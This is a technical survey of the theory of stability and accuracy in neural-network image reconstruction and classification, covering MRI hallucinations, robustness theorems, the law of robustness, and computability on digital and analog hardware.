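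The argument holds for every function Ψ, whether or not an algorithm can compute it, so it concerns a different question from Theorem 2. If a task requires both x and x′ to be recovered accurately, no stable and accurate network for it *exists*, and a better training algorithm wouldn't help. So if a trained reconstruction network is unstable, that alone doesn't show that training missed a stable and equally accurate one.

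A very stable method can miss details that barely affect the measurements. Suppose a change in the measurements changes the output by at most C times as much. Adding a detail h to the image then changes the output by at most C‖Ah‖, where ‖Ah‖ is the size of the change h makes in the measurements. If h has size 1, ‖Ah‖ is 0.01 and C is 10, at most about a tenth of the detail can appear in the reconstruction. This trade-off between stability and accuracy in inverse problems applies to classical methods as well as networks.

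*The troublesome kernel* (2020), by Gottschling, Antun, Adcock and Hansen, develops this argument into a theory of instability and hallucination. A hallucination here is a realistic but false detail in a reconstructed image. Buğday and colleagues summarise the paper's main results as "no free lunch" theorems, in which better performance makes hallucinations more likely and hallucinations are not rare.

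Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, extend the theory to nonlinear measurements. The "feasible set" for measurements y contains every realistic image that could have produced y with the permitted noise. If two images in this set are a distance D apart, any single reconstruction is at least D/2 away from one of them. A method whose outputs are always realistic and consistent with the measurements can't add a false detail larger than the greatest distance between any two images that share a feasible set. But methods that are too stable inevitably add small false details, as do methods that are consistent with the measurements but produce too narrow a range of reconstructions.

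### A condition that makes stable networks computable

Both difficulties disappear if the images are sparse and the null space contains nothing that resembles a difference between two sparse images. The "robust null space property" makes this precise. In its simplest form, it requires constants ρ between 0 and 1 and γ > 0 such that, for every vector x and every set I of at most s positions,

‖x_I‖₂ ≤ ρ‖x_J‖₁/√s + γ‖Ax‖₂.

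Here x_I keeps the entries of x at the positions in I, and x_J keeps all the others. If x lies in the null space, the last term is zero, and the condition requires that no s entries of x outweigh the rest. A vector in the null space must therefore be spread over many positions. Colbrook and colleagues use a more general version with weights and separate sparsity limits for different groups of entries, because images have different numbers of large wavelet coefficients at different scales.

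The property implies that any two sparse vectors satisfy ‖x − x′‖₂ ≤ C‖A(x − x′)‖₂ for some constant C, so two sparse images that are far apart always have clearly different measurements. It also implies that a vector z whose objective value in P3 is close to the minimum must be close to the true image, provided the image is nearly sparse and the noise is small.

Both consequences fail in the two-unknown problem, because (c, 0) and (0, c) have nearly the same objective value and nearly the same measurements. The null space consists of the multiples of (a₂, −a₁). Applying the property to each position separately would require both a₂ ≤ ρa₁ and a₁ ≤ ρa₂, which is impossible for ρ < 1. The positive theorem therefore does not apply to any input to this problem.

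For matrices with the property, Colbrook and colleagues give an algorithm that constructs networks called FIRENETs (fast iterative restarted networks) with a guaranteed error bound. The algorithm starts from an iterative solver for P3. Each step of the solver multiplies vectors by fixed matrices, adds them and applies a simple nonlinear function, much like a layer of a network. The algorithm "unrolls" the solver by writing out a fixed number of these steps as layers.

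Ordinary unrolling gives no guarantee of accuracy in general, as Theorem 2 implies. The improvement comes from restarting. A fixed number of steps reduces the gap between the current objective value and its target by a constant factor. Because of the null space property, a smaller gap means that the current vector is closer to the image. The solver can then restart from that vector with rescaled parameters and reduce the gap by the same factor again. After a number of layers proportional to n, the network φₙ satisfies, up to constants,

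‖φₙ(y) − x‖₂ ≤ δ + e⁻ⁿ,

where δ bounds the noise plus the distance from x to the nearest sparse vector. Raising n by 5 shrinks the second term by a factor of about 150. No amount of depth removes δ. In a test on an image with 2 percent noise and 15 percent of the usual measurements, the error fell exponentially with depth until it reached a floor of this kind.

The algorithm takes the matrix, the sparsity limits and the constants as input. It needs no example images, so a FIRENET is more like a classical solver written as a network than a network that has learned from data. Still, it shows that stable and accurate networks exist for this class of images and that an algorithm can find them.

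The null space property is hard to check for a given matrix, but Colbrook and colleagues prove that it holds with high probability for certain random choices of frequencies. The number of measurements required is roughly the number of large wavelet coefficients times a logarithmic factor. The result applies to their sampling strategy but not to every pattern a hospital scanner might use.

### AUTOMAP, two U-nets and a lost line of text

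Colbrook and colleagues compared FIRENETs with AUTOMAP, an MRI reconstruction network whose developers had claimed "superior immunity to noise". They searched for small perturbations of the measurements that would distort the reconstruction as much as possible. For a brain image, three perturbations of increasing size distorted AUTOMAP's reconstruction until it was completely deformed. The condition number of AA* was 1, so poor conditioning of the matrix did not cause the instability. They then tuned the search much more carefully and ran it on a FIRENET, using perturbations at least as large. The resulting error was at most of the same order as the perturbation. When they gave a 25-layer FIRENET the measurements and used AUTOMAP's output as its initial guess, the combined network was also stable.

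A second test shows that making a network stable can make it lose detail. Colbrook and colleagues trained two networks with the U-net architecture, a standard design for processing images, to reconstruct pictures of ellipses from 15 percent of their frequencies. One was trained on noise-free measurements and the other on measurements with random noise added. The researchers then added a small line of text, "Can u see it?", to a picture. The U-net trained without noise reproduced the text but was unstable under worst-case perturbations. The U-net trained with noise was stable but washed out the text almost entirely. A FIRENET reproduced the text and stayed stable.

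A simple case suggests why noise in training can blur details. If two training images differ by a vector in the null space, they have the same measurements, so the network must give the same output for both. The output with the lowest total squared error is their average, which differs from each image by half the distance between them. Added noise extends this averaging to images with similar measurements.

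The text test uses only one picture, and it puts the U-nets at a disadvantage because they were trained only on ellipses. Text looks very different from ellipses, whereas the FIRENET relies only on the picture being sparse in wavelets. A U-net trained on pictures with fine print might have kept the text even with noise in training.

### Are trained networks less stable than classical methods?

In 2020, Antun, Renna and colleagues reported that almost invisible perturbations caused severe artefacts in the output of several reconstruction networks but hardly affected classical sparse methods. They concluded that deep learning typically produces unstable methods for inverse problems. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, objected that the study had searched for harmful perturbations only for the networks, not for the classical methods.

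Genzel and colleagues trained more than 25 networks and compared them with total-variation minimisation, a classical method that favours images with few changes in brightness. For each method, they searched for the perturbation of a given size that caused the largest error. They found networks at least as robust as the classical method in every scenario, including knee scans from fastMRI, New York University's public collection of MRI data. With artificial images of ellipses, the networks' errors were almost invisible for perturbations of up to 3 percent of the measurements.

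They attribute much of the earlier instability to training on noise-free data, which they call an "inverse crime", a term for testing a method on unrealistically clean simulations. In one test with handwritten digits, a network trained without noise broke down at about 15 percent adversarial noise. Adding random noise during training was an effective remedy. Colbrook and colleagues later tested the same remedy with their line of text. Both groups agree that it improves stability, but they disagree about how much accuracy is lost.

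Another experiment by Genzel and colleagues supports the argument about the null space. Strong perturbations made one of their networks add false ellipses to an image. The classical method also produced the false ellipses when given the same perturbed measurements, because the perturbation had added the traces of real-looking ellipses to those measurements. Both methods became less robust with the original fastMRI sampling pattern, which skips whole lines of frequencies, because vertical features lay closer to the null space.

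Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, ran a similar comparison on ten knee images. They tested two trained networks (a U-net and VarNet, then the state of the art), an untrained network, and a classical method that minimises an ℓ₁-norm as in P2. Every method was vulnerable to perturbations designed for it. Perturbations designed for the U-net had only a mild effect on the classical method, as Antun and colleagues had found, but those designed for the classical method also had only a mild effect on the U-net. Darestani and colleagues caution against ranking the methods by these results, since a search may find the worst perturbation for one method and miss it for another.

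The vulnerability of the classical method is consistent with the theorem about FIRENETs. The theorem assumes the null space property and nearly sparse images, and it allows an error proportional to the perturbation, with a constant that depends on the matrix. Darestani and colleagues sampled whole lines of frequencies, as is usual with fastMRI data, and nothing guarantees that the null space property holds for this pattern with a useful constant.

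Their results on small details also differ from the text test. On 22 knee images in which annotators had marked real abnormalities, VarNet recovered the marked regions best, followed by the U-net, the untrained network and the classical method. This is better evidence about clinical use than a line of text among ellipses, because doctors look for abnormalities like these. However, the training data came from the same collection of knee scans, so the comparison provides little evidence about abnormalities that are rare or missing in the training data, where a network's learned assumptions are most likely to fail.

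Noise level explains part of the remaining disagreement. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) notes that networks often fail to reach high accuracy even with very little noise, but shows that they can be very robust relative to the noise when there is a lot of it. In one test by Genzel and colleagues, the classical method could recover noise-free signals exactly, but the networks did better at medium and high noise.

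The evidence on the direct comparison favours Genzel, Darestani and their colleagues, because they attacked both kinds of methods and found no general advantage for the classical ones. Their results don't refute the argument behind *The troublesome kernel*, which shows that no method can stably recover details that barely affect the measurements.

### Evidence from 2026

With newer attacks, an attacker can choose which false detail appears. Buğday and colleagues searched for perturbations that would make existing U-net and VarNet models add a short white line to fastMRI images. For brain scans, the perturbations changed a crude reconstruction made without a network by about 1 percent on average, but changed the U-net's output by 76 percent and VarNet's by 10 percent. A short line can hardly account for a 76 percent change, so the attack probably disturbed much of the rest of the image too.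 Standard measures of image quality did not reliably distinguish reconstructions with false details from sound ones. The study did not attack a classical method, so it doesn't settle the earlier dispute, and Buğday and colleagues say the field has reached no consensus.

False details also appear without an adversarial attack. In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, a competition between reconstruction networks, one entry produced a false blood vessel, possibly because of surgical staples, and some entries turned abnormalities into normal-looking brain structures. Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, an AI reconstruction method, in accelerated MRI scans. Image quality was as good as or better than in standard scans in 95.7 percent of the sequences, but new artefacts appeared in 84.8 percent, and some could have been mistaken for signs of disease. High overall image quality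 is therefore poor evidence that every detail is real.

Recent work tries to manage the trade-off in two ways. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* (2026) trains networks against the worst perturbations in a chosen range, which in some cases amounts to penalising the network's Lipschitz constant. These networks were more robust than the comparison methods on tasks such as deblurring and computed tomography. Iagaru and colleagues instead estimate how much the images that fit a given set of measurements can differ. Their algorithm doesn't need the true image, but it does need a collection of realistic images to search. If two very different images in that collection fit the same scan, the user can't distinguish them from the measurements alone and knows that some details of any reconstruction may be wrong.

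## Why a network of fixed size can be accurate but unstable

The barriers described so far come from inexact data or from measurements that lose information. Classification has another barrier even when the data are exact and complete, which appears when someone fixes the size of a network before knowing how much data it must fit. Theorem 2.2 of Bastounis and colleagues, the companion to their Theorem 3.4, makes this precise, and its proof uses the same row of points.

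### A shortcut through the second coordinate

In that row, the k-th point has first coordinate x₁ = 1/(k + ½). The odd points (k = 1, 3, 5, …) have label 0 and second coordinate 0, and the even points have label 1 and a small second coordinate δ. The correct label depends only on x₁. It is 1 if 1/x₁, rounded up to a whole number, is odd, and 0 if even.

As in the proof of Theorem 3.4, the output x₂/δ matches every label. A single neuron can compute it, and it is correct even at points in the row outside the training data. But changing the second coordinate of an even point from δ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, although the correct label is still 1. The same change works at every even point, so it is a *universal* adversarial perturbation, and δ can be arbitrarily small. The second coordinate plays the same role as the blue line in the fire-truck example.

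### Counting straight pieces

In the example with classifiers A and B, a small network could avoid the shortcut by using x₁. Here it can't, because the labels alternate too often. Once δ has been removed, all the points lie on a line. As x₁ moves along this line, each neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off at most once. N₁ neurons therefore cut the line into at most N₁ + 1 stretches, and on each stretch the layer's output is a straight-line function of x₁. The neurons of the second layer can each switch once more within every stretch, which cuts it into at most N₂ + 1 parts. The output of the whole network has at most

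M = (N₁+1)(N₂+1)···(N_{L−1}+1)

straight pieces.

Among 3M neighbouring points, at least three in a row must lie on the same piece, and their labels are 0, 1, 0 or 1, 0, 1. A straight line can't change direction, so it is off by at least ½ at one of the three. This argument gives the number of training points in Theorem 3.4, such as 303 for one hidden layer of 100 neurons. Applying a threshold to the output doesn't help, because a threshold never reverses the order of two outputs.

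So every network of this size makes a mistake somewhere on the flattened row. If the network is accurate on the original points, the mistake must be at an even point, because the odd points have not moved. The network is therefore accurate but has an adversarial perturbation of size δ. This argument applies regardless of how the network was found.

### The three parts of Theorem 2.2

The theorem extends the argument to random samples. For any ε > 0, there is an uncountable family of probability distributions on points of this kind. Choose one of them, then any architecture, a failure probability p between 0 and 1, and a whole number q ≥ 1. Draw r training points and s validation points independently, with

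r + s ≥ C · max{ p⁻³, q^(3/2) [(N₁+1)···(N_{L−1}+1)]^(3/2) },

where C is a constant. With probability above 1 − p, all of the following hold:

1. Some network of the chosen architecture labels all r + s points correctly. It therefore minimises every cost function that is zero only when the outputs match the labels.
2. For every network of that architecture, some perturbation smaller than ε, in at most two coordinates, puts the output at least ½ away from the correct label at q or more of the points.
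3. A network ψ of a different size gives the correct label everywhere within a distance (C·max(r, s)/p)⁻⁴ of all the points.

The exponents come from how often the distribution produces each point. The probability of the k-th point falls roughly like k^(−3/2), so n draws contain many repeats and about n^(2/3) different points, which is why the number of straight pieces appears with the power 3/2. The largest k among n draws is of order n². Neighbouring points that far along the row are about 1/k² apart, or about n^(−4), which gives the fourth power in part 3.

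In 2019, Thesing and colleagues wrote that there was no known way to construct the stable network, but the proof of Theorem 2.2 gives an explicit formula for it. For each point with label 1, four neurons form a bump, a function of x₁ that rises to 1, stays flat around the point and falls back to 0. The sum of the bumps is ψ, which depends only on x₁. In the proof, it has about 2C(max(r, s)/p)² hidden neurons. Bumps around only the points drawn would be enough, but the network would still have to grow with the data, because its number of straight pieces must increase with the number of alternations.

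Theorem 2.2 is therefore about which networks exist, not about what algorithms can compute. No network with the fixed architecture is both stable and accurate, but a larger network can be, and anyone who knows that only x₁ matters can write one down.

### Adversarial training, more data and other costs

Adversarial training, the most common defence, replaces each training example with the worst perturbed version that the algorithm can find. Part 2 applies to every network with this architecture, including the one that adversarial training selects. If the training makes that network more stable on these data, the network must lose some accuracy. The same reasoning applies when the cost function includes a penalty, such as one on large weights.

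If the architecture stays the same, collecting more data increases the guaranteed number q of vulnerable points, which can grow in proportion to (r + s)^(2/3). Bastounis and colleagues point out that s can be 1, in which case almost all the vulnerable points are from the training set.

The theorem fixes the architecture first and then lets the amount of data grow, so people who choose a network to suit their data set can avoid its conclusion by picking a larger one with enough straight pieces. But the larger architecture also contains the shortcut x₂/δ, which has the same zero loss as ψ, so size alone doesn't determine whether training will produce ψ or the shortcut.

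The loss can fail to distinguish stable networks from unstable ones. In a follow-up paper, *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023) construct data for which a stable and an unstable network have the same architecture and both make no errors. With 1,000 data points, the unstable network is unstable on at least 400 of them, except with a probability of about two in a billion. These points lie exactly on its decision boundary, so random perturbations are enough to change its answer there. The weights of the two networks can also be arbitrarily close. The last step of each network depends only on whether a number is negative, so one can shrink all the weights of a ReLU network of this kind towards zero without changing any answer, and two networks shrunk this way also approach each other. Adversarial training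 might help in this setting, since a stable network of the right size exists, but according to the paper, checking all the perturbations around each example can be overwhelming when there are many inputs.

### How much data the theorem needs

For three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and q = 1, the bracket in the condition, raised to the power 3/2, is about 3 × 10¹³. The proof requires C to be about 4 million, so the total is about 10²⁰ samples. A constant of a few thousand would be enough for this term, but the total would still be around 10¹⁷. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has about 1.4 × 10⁷ images. Each further layer of 1,000 neurons multiplies the requirement by about 32,000. With q = 1, the theorem guarantees only one vulnerable point among these samples.

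Much of this requirement comes from random sampling. If someone chooses the points deliberately, 3M neighbouring points are enough, or about 3 billion for the same three layers. But no data set of eight-bit images could contain even the 303 points for the small network, because one pixel has only 256 possible values.

Part 3 also guarantees stability only within a tiny radius, which is always below 10⁻⁵⁰ because the condition requires more than ten million samples. Neighbouring double-precision numbers near 2/3 are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart, and storing 2/3 in this format changes it by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. The guaranteed radius understates the stability at most of the points, because it depends on the closest pair in the row and the constants are loose. For the first 303 points, a lemma in the paper gives a radius of about 7 × 10⁻⁷.

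If δ is more than twice the guaranteed radius, the shortcut x₂/δ, with a threshold at ½, is also correct everywhere within that radius, so the guarantee in part 3 gives ψ no advantage over the shortcut. The theorem allows a smaller δ because ε is arbitrary, but then both the instability and its remedy involve only changes smaller than about 10⁻⁵⁰.

### Which of the two networks is more stable?

For larger δ, the networks differ in *which* changes they tolerate. The table compares them on the first 303 points with δ = 0.01. The average in the last row weights each point by its probability in the theorem.

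| | Shortcut x₂/δ | Bumps in x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | 1 | 604 |
| Correct on the 303 points | all | all |
| Correct after δ is removed | odd points only | all |
| Lipschitz constant | 100 | at least 92,000 |
| Average distance to the decision boundary | 0.005 | about 0.04 |

Measured by the Lipschitz constant, the shortcut is about 900 times more stable than the bumps. The last two points are only 0.000011 apart in x₁ and have different labels, so any network that relies on x₁ alone must be extremely steep between them. But the bumps are more stable when measured by the average distance to the decision boundary, because the most frequent points are also the most widely spaced.

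The shortcut counts as unstable only because the correct label is defined as a function of x₁. If label 1 instead meant a second coordinate above δ/2, the shortcut would be right after the perturbation and the bumps would be wrong. All 303 examples fit both rules, so only the definition of the problem determines which rule is correct. In the fire-truck example, by contrast, people already know that the truck matters and the blue line doesn't.

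### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, also connect robustness with size, but they measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant. Suppose there are n training examples with d inputs each, and that the labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain random noise with average variance σ². If the mean squared error of a function on the training data is below σ² by some margin τ, the function must have fitted part of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke prove that, with high probability, every such function f from a class with P parameters satisfies, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

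Lip(f) ≥ (τ/σ) · √(nd/P).

About n parameters are generally enough to fit n labels. To fit them with a Lipschitz constant near 1, a network needs about nd.

The law requires data that satisfy "isoperimetry". For some constant c, every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L must satisfy

P( |f(x) − E f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where E f is the average of f over the data distribution. In high dimensions, a smooth function is then almost constant on nearly all of the data. Points spread evenly over a sphere have this property, as do suitably scaled Gaussian data.

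The proof is easiest to see when the labels are coin tosses, 1 or −1. A function that fits them must be close to 1 at about half of the points and close to −1 at the others. But isoperimetry keeps a smooth function near a single value, so at least one of these two outputs occurs with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). The chance that a given function fits all n points is then about exp(−nd/L²). For a collection of K functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most K times as large. With P parameters of limited size, K is roughly e^P, so a fit is very unlikely unless P is at least about nd/L².

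The bound can't be improved by much. For points on a sphere, one can put a bump of height yᵢ around each data point xᵢ and add the bumps. The sum fits every label with a Lipschitz constant of order 1, and describing it takes n(d + 1) numbers.

### A worked number

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has n = 60,000 training images of d = 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million. Ignoring constant factors, a network with 60,000 parameters that fits the noise would have a Lipschitz constant of at least √784 = 28. But real images don't fill all 784 dimensions. Bubeck and Sellke guess an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which means a smooth fit would need between one and ten million parameters. They compare this range with an earlier experiment in which accuracy under attack jumped from roughly 10 to 90 percent at about 200,000 parameters and reached 95 percent at about three million.

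"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" estimates that good robust models for ImageNet need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, while the networks trained for robustness at the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. The paper calls this whole discussion "highly speculative", and the ImageNet estimate is especially uncertain because it assumes an effective dimension in the thousands, while the paper also cites an estimate of about 40. With that value, the number of training images times the effective dimension is about 6 × 10⁸, a parameter count those networks already had.

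The constants are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to calculate the required size. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves the law with explicit but unoptimised constants. For isoperimetric data with c = 1 and the same n and d as MNIST, the paper's lower bound exceeds 1 only for networks with fewer than about 50 parameters. The law is good evidence about how the required size grows with n and d, but it doesn't yet give a usable minimum size for a real network.

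### Where the two results part ways

Theorem 2.2 and the law each show that a network can be too small to be both accurate and robust on its data, but their assumptions are almost opposite. Theorem 2.2 needs only two inputs and puts no limit on the weights, but its data have a very special form. The law covers a broad range of high-dimensional data and almost any kind of parametrised function, but it requires noisy labels, because without noise a small, smooth function might fit everything. It therefore doesn't apply to Theorem 2.2, where the labels are exact. As Bubeck and Sellke note, it also doesn't apply if training stops before the error falls below the noise level.

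For deeper networks, the law needs limits on the weights. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network that violates it using one adjustable parameter of enormous range. They left open whether the law holds without such limits for two layers. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved that it does, up to a logarithmic factor, for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activation functions. The proof uses the network's kinks, the places where its straight pieces meet. Kinks along different hyperplanes can't cancel each other, so if the network has Lipschitz constant L, its slope can't change by more than 2L at any kink, however large the original weights are. Robust fitting then takes roughly one neuron per data point.

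The factor d comes from the isoperimetry assumption. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) removes this assumption, and the lower bound for general bounded data falls to about √(n/P), which no longer rules out a smooth fit with n parameters. Peter keeps the original rate under weaker conditions, for example when the training examples form a Markov chain (a sequence in which each example depends on the one before) instead of being independent.

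Making a network larger is also not enough to make it robust. Peter cites a 2023 analysis by Bombari and colleagues of "random features" models, in which training adjusts only the last layer. By their measure of sensitivity, these models are not robust no matter how many parameters they have.

The Lipschitz constant can be a misleading measure of a classifier's stability, because multiplying the network's output by a positive constant changes the Lipschitz constant but not the predicted classes. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the average distance to the decision boundary, as in the last row of the table. The paper proves that, for isoperimetric data that no classifier in the family considered labels perfectly, a classifier with about n parameters that fits its n training examples must have a small average distance. Combining a close fit with a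 large average distance requires about nd parameters. In the paper's experiments on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, wider networks had larger average distances. Even when the average distance is large, individual points can lie very close to the boundary.

Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, come closest to the setting of Theorem 2.2, with exact labels and no probability distribution. They ask how many parameters a ReLU network needs to keep the correct label within a radius μ of each of N points, for every possible data set. The number depends on ρ, the ratio of μ to half the smallest distance between points with different labels. When ρ is below 1/(5N√d), about √N parameters are enough, up to logarithmic factors, which is no more than plain fitting requires. Larger ρ requires more parameters. For some data sets, the first hidden layer must have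 at least ρ²·min(N − 1, d) neurons. With N = 60,000, d = 784 and ρ = ½, that means 196 neurons and about 150,000 weights in that layer alone. These counts allow weights of any size and precision, so they don't contradict the much larger number nd in the law of robustness.

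## How the answer depends on the computer and on the number of limits allowed

The impossibility results for inexact data apply to algorithms that receive their numbers as approximations and must halt with an answer. Some of the unsolvable problems become solvable if the machine can handle real numbers exactly, or if the algorithm may keep improving its answer forever, but both changes have drawbacks.

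### When a program supplies the numbers

In those results an oracle supplies the digits, and it may describe any real number. In practice the numbers often come from another program, which might make them easier to handle. A real number is computable if some Turing machine, given any n, can output a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of it. All fractions are computable, and so are √2 and π. Most real numbers are not, because there are only countably many Turing machines.

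A function f is *Borel–Turing computable* if one Turing machine can turn computable approximations of any computable x into arbitrarily accurate approximations of f(x). *Banach–Mazur computability* is weaker and requires only that f turn computable sequences into computable sequences. A sequence x₁, x₂, … is computable if a single program can approximate every xₙ to any accuracy. Every Borel–Turing computable function is also Banach–Mazur computable, so a function that is not Banach–Mazur computable is not computable in any of the usual senses.

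Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022), in *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware*, prove that two image reconstruction problems fail this test, P1 (basis pursuit) with a noise allowance η below 1/4 and P3 (the square-root lasso) with a rational λ below 5/4. No Banach–Mazur computable function of the matrix A and the measurements y stays within 1/4 of a solution of P1, or within 1/8 of a solution of P3, for all inputs up to a certain size. The function has to work for every matrix of the given dimensions, so the theorem does not rule out a solver built for one particular matrix.

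The two-unknown problem of minimising |x₁| + |x₂| subject to a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1 is enough to explain the proof. Let P₁, P₂, and so on be a list of all computer programs. In the n-th input, let a₂ = 1, and let a₁ = 1 + 2⁻ᵗ if Pₙ halts after t steps and a₁ = 1 if it never halts. One program can approximate every input in this list. To find a₁ to within 2⁻ᵏ, it runs Pₙ for k steps. If Pₙ halts within those steps, the program calculates a₁ from t. Otherwise it outputs 1, which is within 2⁻ᵏ of a₁.

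Now suppose that a computable function always outputs a point less than 1/4 away from a solution. For the tie (1, 1), the solution near the function's output has at least one coordinate of ½ or more. Suppose this is x₂ (the argument for x₁ is the same with the two coefficients exchanged). The output then has x₂ above 1/4 if Pₙ never halts. If Pₙ halts, the only solution has x₂ = 0, so the output has x₂ below 1/4. We could therefore decide whether Pₙ halts by computing x₂ accurately enough to see which side of 1/4 it is on. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so no such computable function exists.

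Every a₁ in this list is a fraction, but no program can write down all the numerators and denominators, because doing so would also solve the halting problem. Restricting the inputs to rational numbers therefore doesn't help unless the algorithm receives them as fractions. As with the earlier theorems, good conditioning doesn't help either. Boche and colleagues prove a similar result for well-conditioned inputs, with an error of at least 1/10.

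Their theorem covers less than the earlier oracle theorems in one respect. It concerns functions, which give one output for each input. An algorithm might return different correct solutions when it receives different approximations of the same input, and the oracle theorems rule out such algorithms too.

### Exact arithmetic

A BSS machine stores real numbers exactly and adds, multiplies or compares them in single steps. In *Inverse Problems are Solvable on Real Number Signal Processing Hardware*, Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022) reach the opposite conclusion for this machine. If all numbers are real and the inputs are exact, one BSS machine solves P1 for every matrix and measurement vector of a given size, and another does the same for P2, the ordinary lasso.

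The proof turns each problem into one about polynomials. It writes every unknown xᵢ as a difference wᵢ − zᵢ of two non-negative numbers, so that the sum of all the wᵢ and zᵢ can replace ‖x‖₁. The condition ‖A(w − z) − y‖₂² ≤ η² is then a polynomial inequality. A method that goes back to Alfred Tarski can minimise a polynomial under such conditions in finitely many exact steps. The method is too slow for many applications, but the question here is only whether an algorithm exists.

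A BSS machine cannot compute square roots exactly, because they don't result from finitely many additions, multiplications and comparisons. A Turing machine can approximate them as closely as anyone likes, so a BSS machine is not stronger in every respect. The method therefore doesn't directly apply to P3, which contains an unsquared length, or to complex numbers such as MRI measurements, since the absolute value of a + bi is √(a² + b²). To avoid this square root, Boche and colleagues replace the absolute value with |a| + |b| in the quantity to be minimised, which makes the problem solvable but also changes it.

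The barrier returns if a BSS machine receives only approximate inputs, because the theorems about inexact data also cover machines that compute exactly with real numbers. Boche and colleagues object that supplying data this way removes the main strength of the BSS model. They are right, but the practical question is then whether any device can receive exact data.

### Analog hardware and noise

No BSS machine exists. Boche and colleagues point to neuromorphic chips, which imitate nervous systems and represent some quantities by voltages or currents instead of binary digits. IBM, Intel and Samsung have worked on such chips, partly because the chips could save a lot of energy. Boche and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether and to what extent anyone can build hardware that behaves like a BSS machine.

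Noise is a strong reason for doubt. In the two-unknown problem, the whole advantage of exact arithmetic comes from one comparison, which has to be right even if the coefficients differ by only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A circuit whose voltages fluctuate by one part in a million can't reliably detect a difference of even one part in a billion. Averaging repeated readings reduces random noise only with the square root of their number, so detecting that difference would take about a million readings. This would gain the circuit only about three decimal digits, and a digital machine can also get more digits by querying the oracle. A noisy analog device is therefore subject to the barrier for inexact inputs. The scanner's measurements are also noisy before they reach any computer.

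Negative results in the BSS model are more informative about analog hardware than positive ones, because an analog device is very unlikely to solve a problem that is unsolvable even with exact real numbers.

### What rounding restores

Engineers usually round all values to a limited set, which is called quantisation. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) examines how quantisation affects two kinds of failure. In a "Type 1" failure, no algorithm solves the task. In a "Type 2" failure, a computable solution exists, but no algorithm can find it from data.

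Classification of real-valued inputs usually involves a Type 1 failure. Computable functions are continuous, so they cannot jump from one class to another. If the possible inputs form one connected region, such as all images with continuously varying brightness, the only computable classifiers are those that put everything in the same class. If there is a gap between the classes, the difficulty disappears. To separate the numbers between 0 and 1 from those between 2 and 3, a program only has to check whether the input is above or below 1.5. (Boche and colleagues also state that classes at distance zero always make a classifier non-computable, which is too strong. For inputs between 0 and 2 other than 1, reading enough digits always shows on which side of 1 the input lies.)

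Their Type 2 result concerns data generated by an unknown network with a known architecture. Given any number n of data points, no algorithm can recover the function of every such network exactly, even with the most helpful data points. The impossibility depends on requiring exact recovery. If errors up to some ε are acceptable, an algorithm can match the training data by trying one network after another until one fits. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Bastounis and colleagues on classifiers, because a perfect fit always exists here. On their data with δ = 0, no network of the chosen size fits, so the search would never end.

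With integer weights and data, an algorithm can always find a network that fits the training points exactly. Another theorem guarantees that every integer network has a data set from which an algorithm can recover the network's whole function. This is weaker than it sounds, because the data set can be chosen to suit the network. A single input could encode the network as a number, and the algorithm would only have to decode it.

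Quantisation also removes the Type 1 failure when the number of possible inputs is finite, because a program can then contain a table of all the answers. For eight-bit images of 28 × 28 pixels, that table would have about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ entries. Such a program exists for any labelling of the images, but knowing that it exists does not help us find it.

The drawback of rounding is that no algorithm can always tell whether it has changed the answer to the original problem. Suppose that numbers above 0.3 belong to class 1, and that a program rounds its input to the nearest whole number before classifying it. Inputs of 0.2 and 0.4 both become 0, so the program classifies 0.2 correctly and 0.4 incorrectly. To tell the two cases apart for all inputs, an algorithm would have to decide whether a real number is above 0.3, which rounding was meant to avoid. Boche and colleagues prove that the same problem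 arises whenever the original function is not computable. It does not arise if the original task is already discrete, as in chess or Go.

### One limit or two

Practical solvers for P1 and P3 usually produce a sequence of improving answers and use some rule to decide when to stop. Many provably converge, but the theorem on digital hardware implies that no Turing machine can determine, for every input and every tolerance γ, a step at which the current answer is within γ of a solution.

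The two-unknown problem has a simple procedure of this kind. At step n, it reads n binary places of each coefficient. If these places show which coefficient is larger, it outputs the end of the segment where only that coefficient's variable is nonzero. Otherwise, it outputs the midpoint. If the coefficients are equal, the midpoint is correct at every step. If they differ, the procedure eventually switches to the correct end and stays there. It therefore converges on every input, but as long as it outputs the midpoint, nobody can know whether it will switch later.

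The Solvability Complexity Index (SCI) is the least number of successive limits that a problem requires. Sorg (2026), in *Foundational Analysis of the Solvability Complexity Index*, gives the definition in terms of "towers" of algorithms. A tower of height k is a family of algorithms with k whole-number indices, each of which reads finitely many data and halts, such that for every input ι

Ξ(ι) = lim_{nₖ→∞} … lim_{n₁→∞} Γ_{nₖ,…,n₁}(ι).

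The limits are taken one after another, starting with n₁, and in general they cannot be merged or reordered. The procedure above is a tower of height 1, and no halting algorithm solves the two-unknown problem when ties are allowed, so that problem's index is exactly 1.

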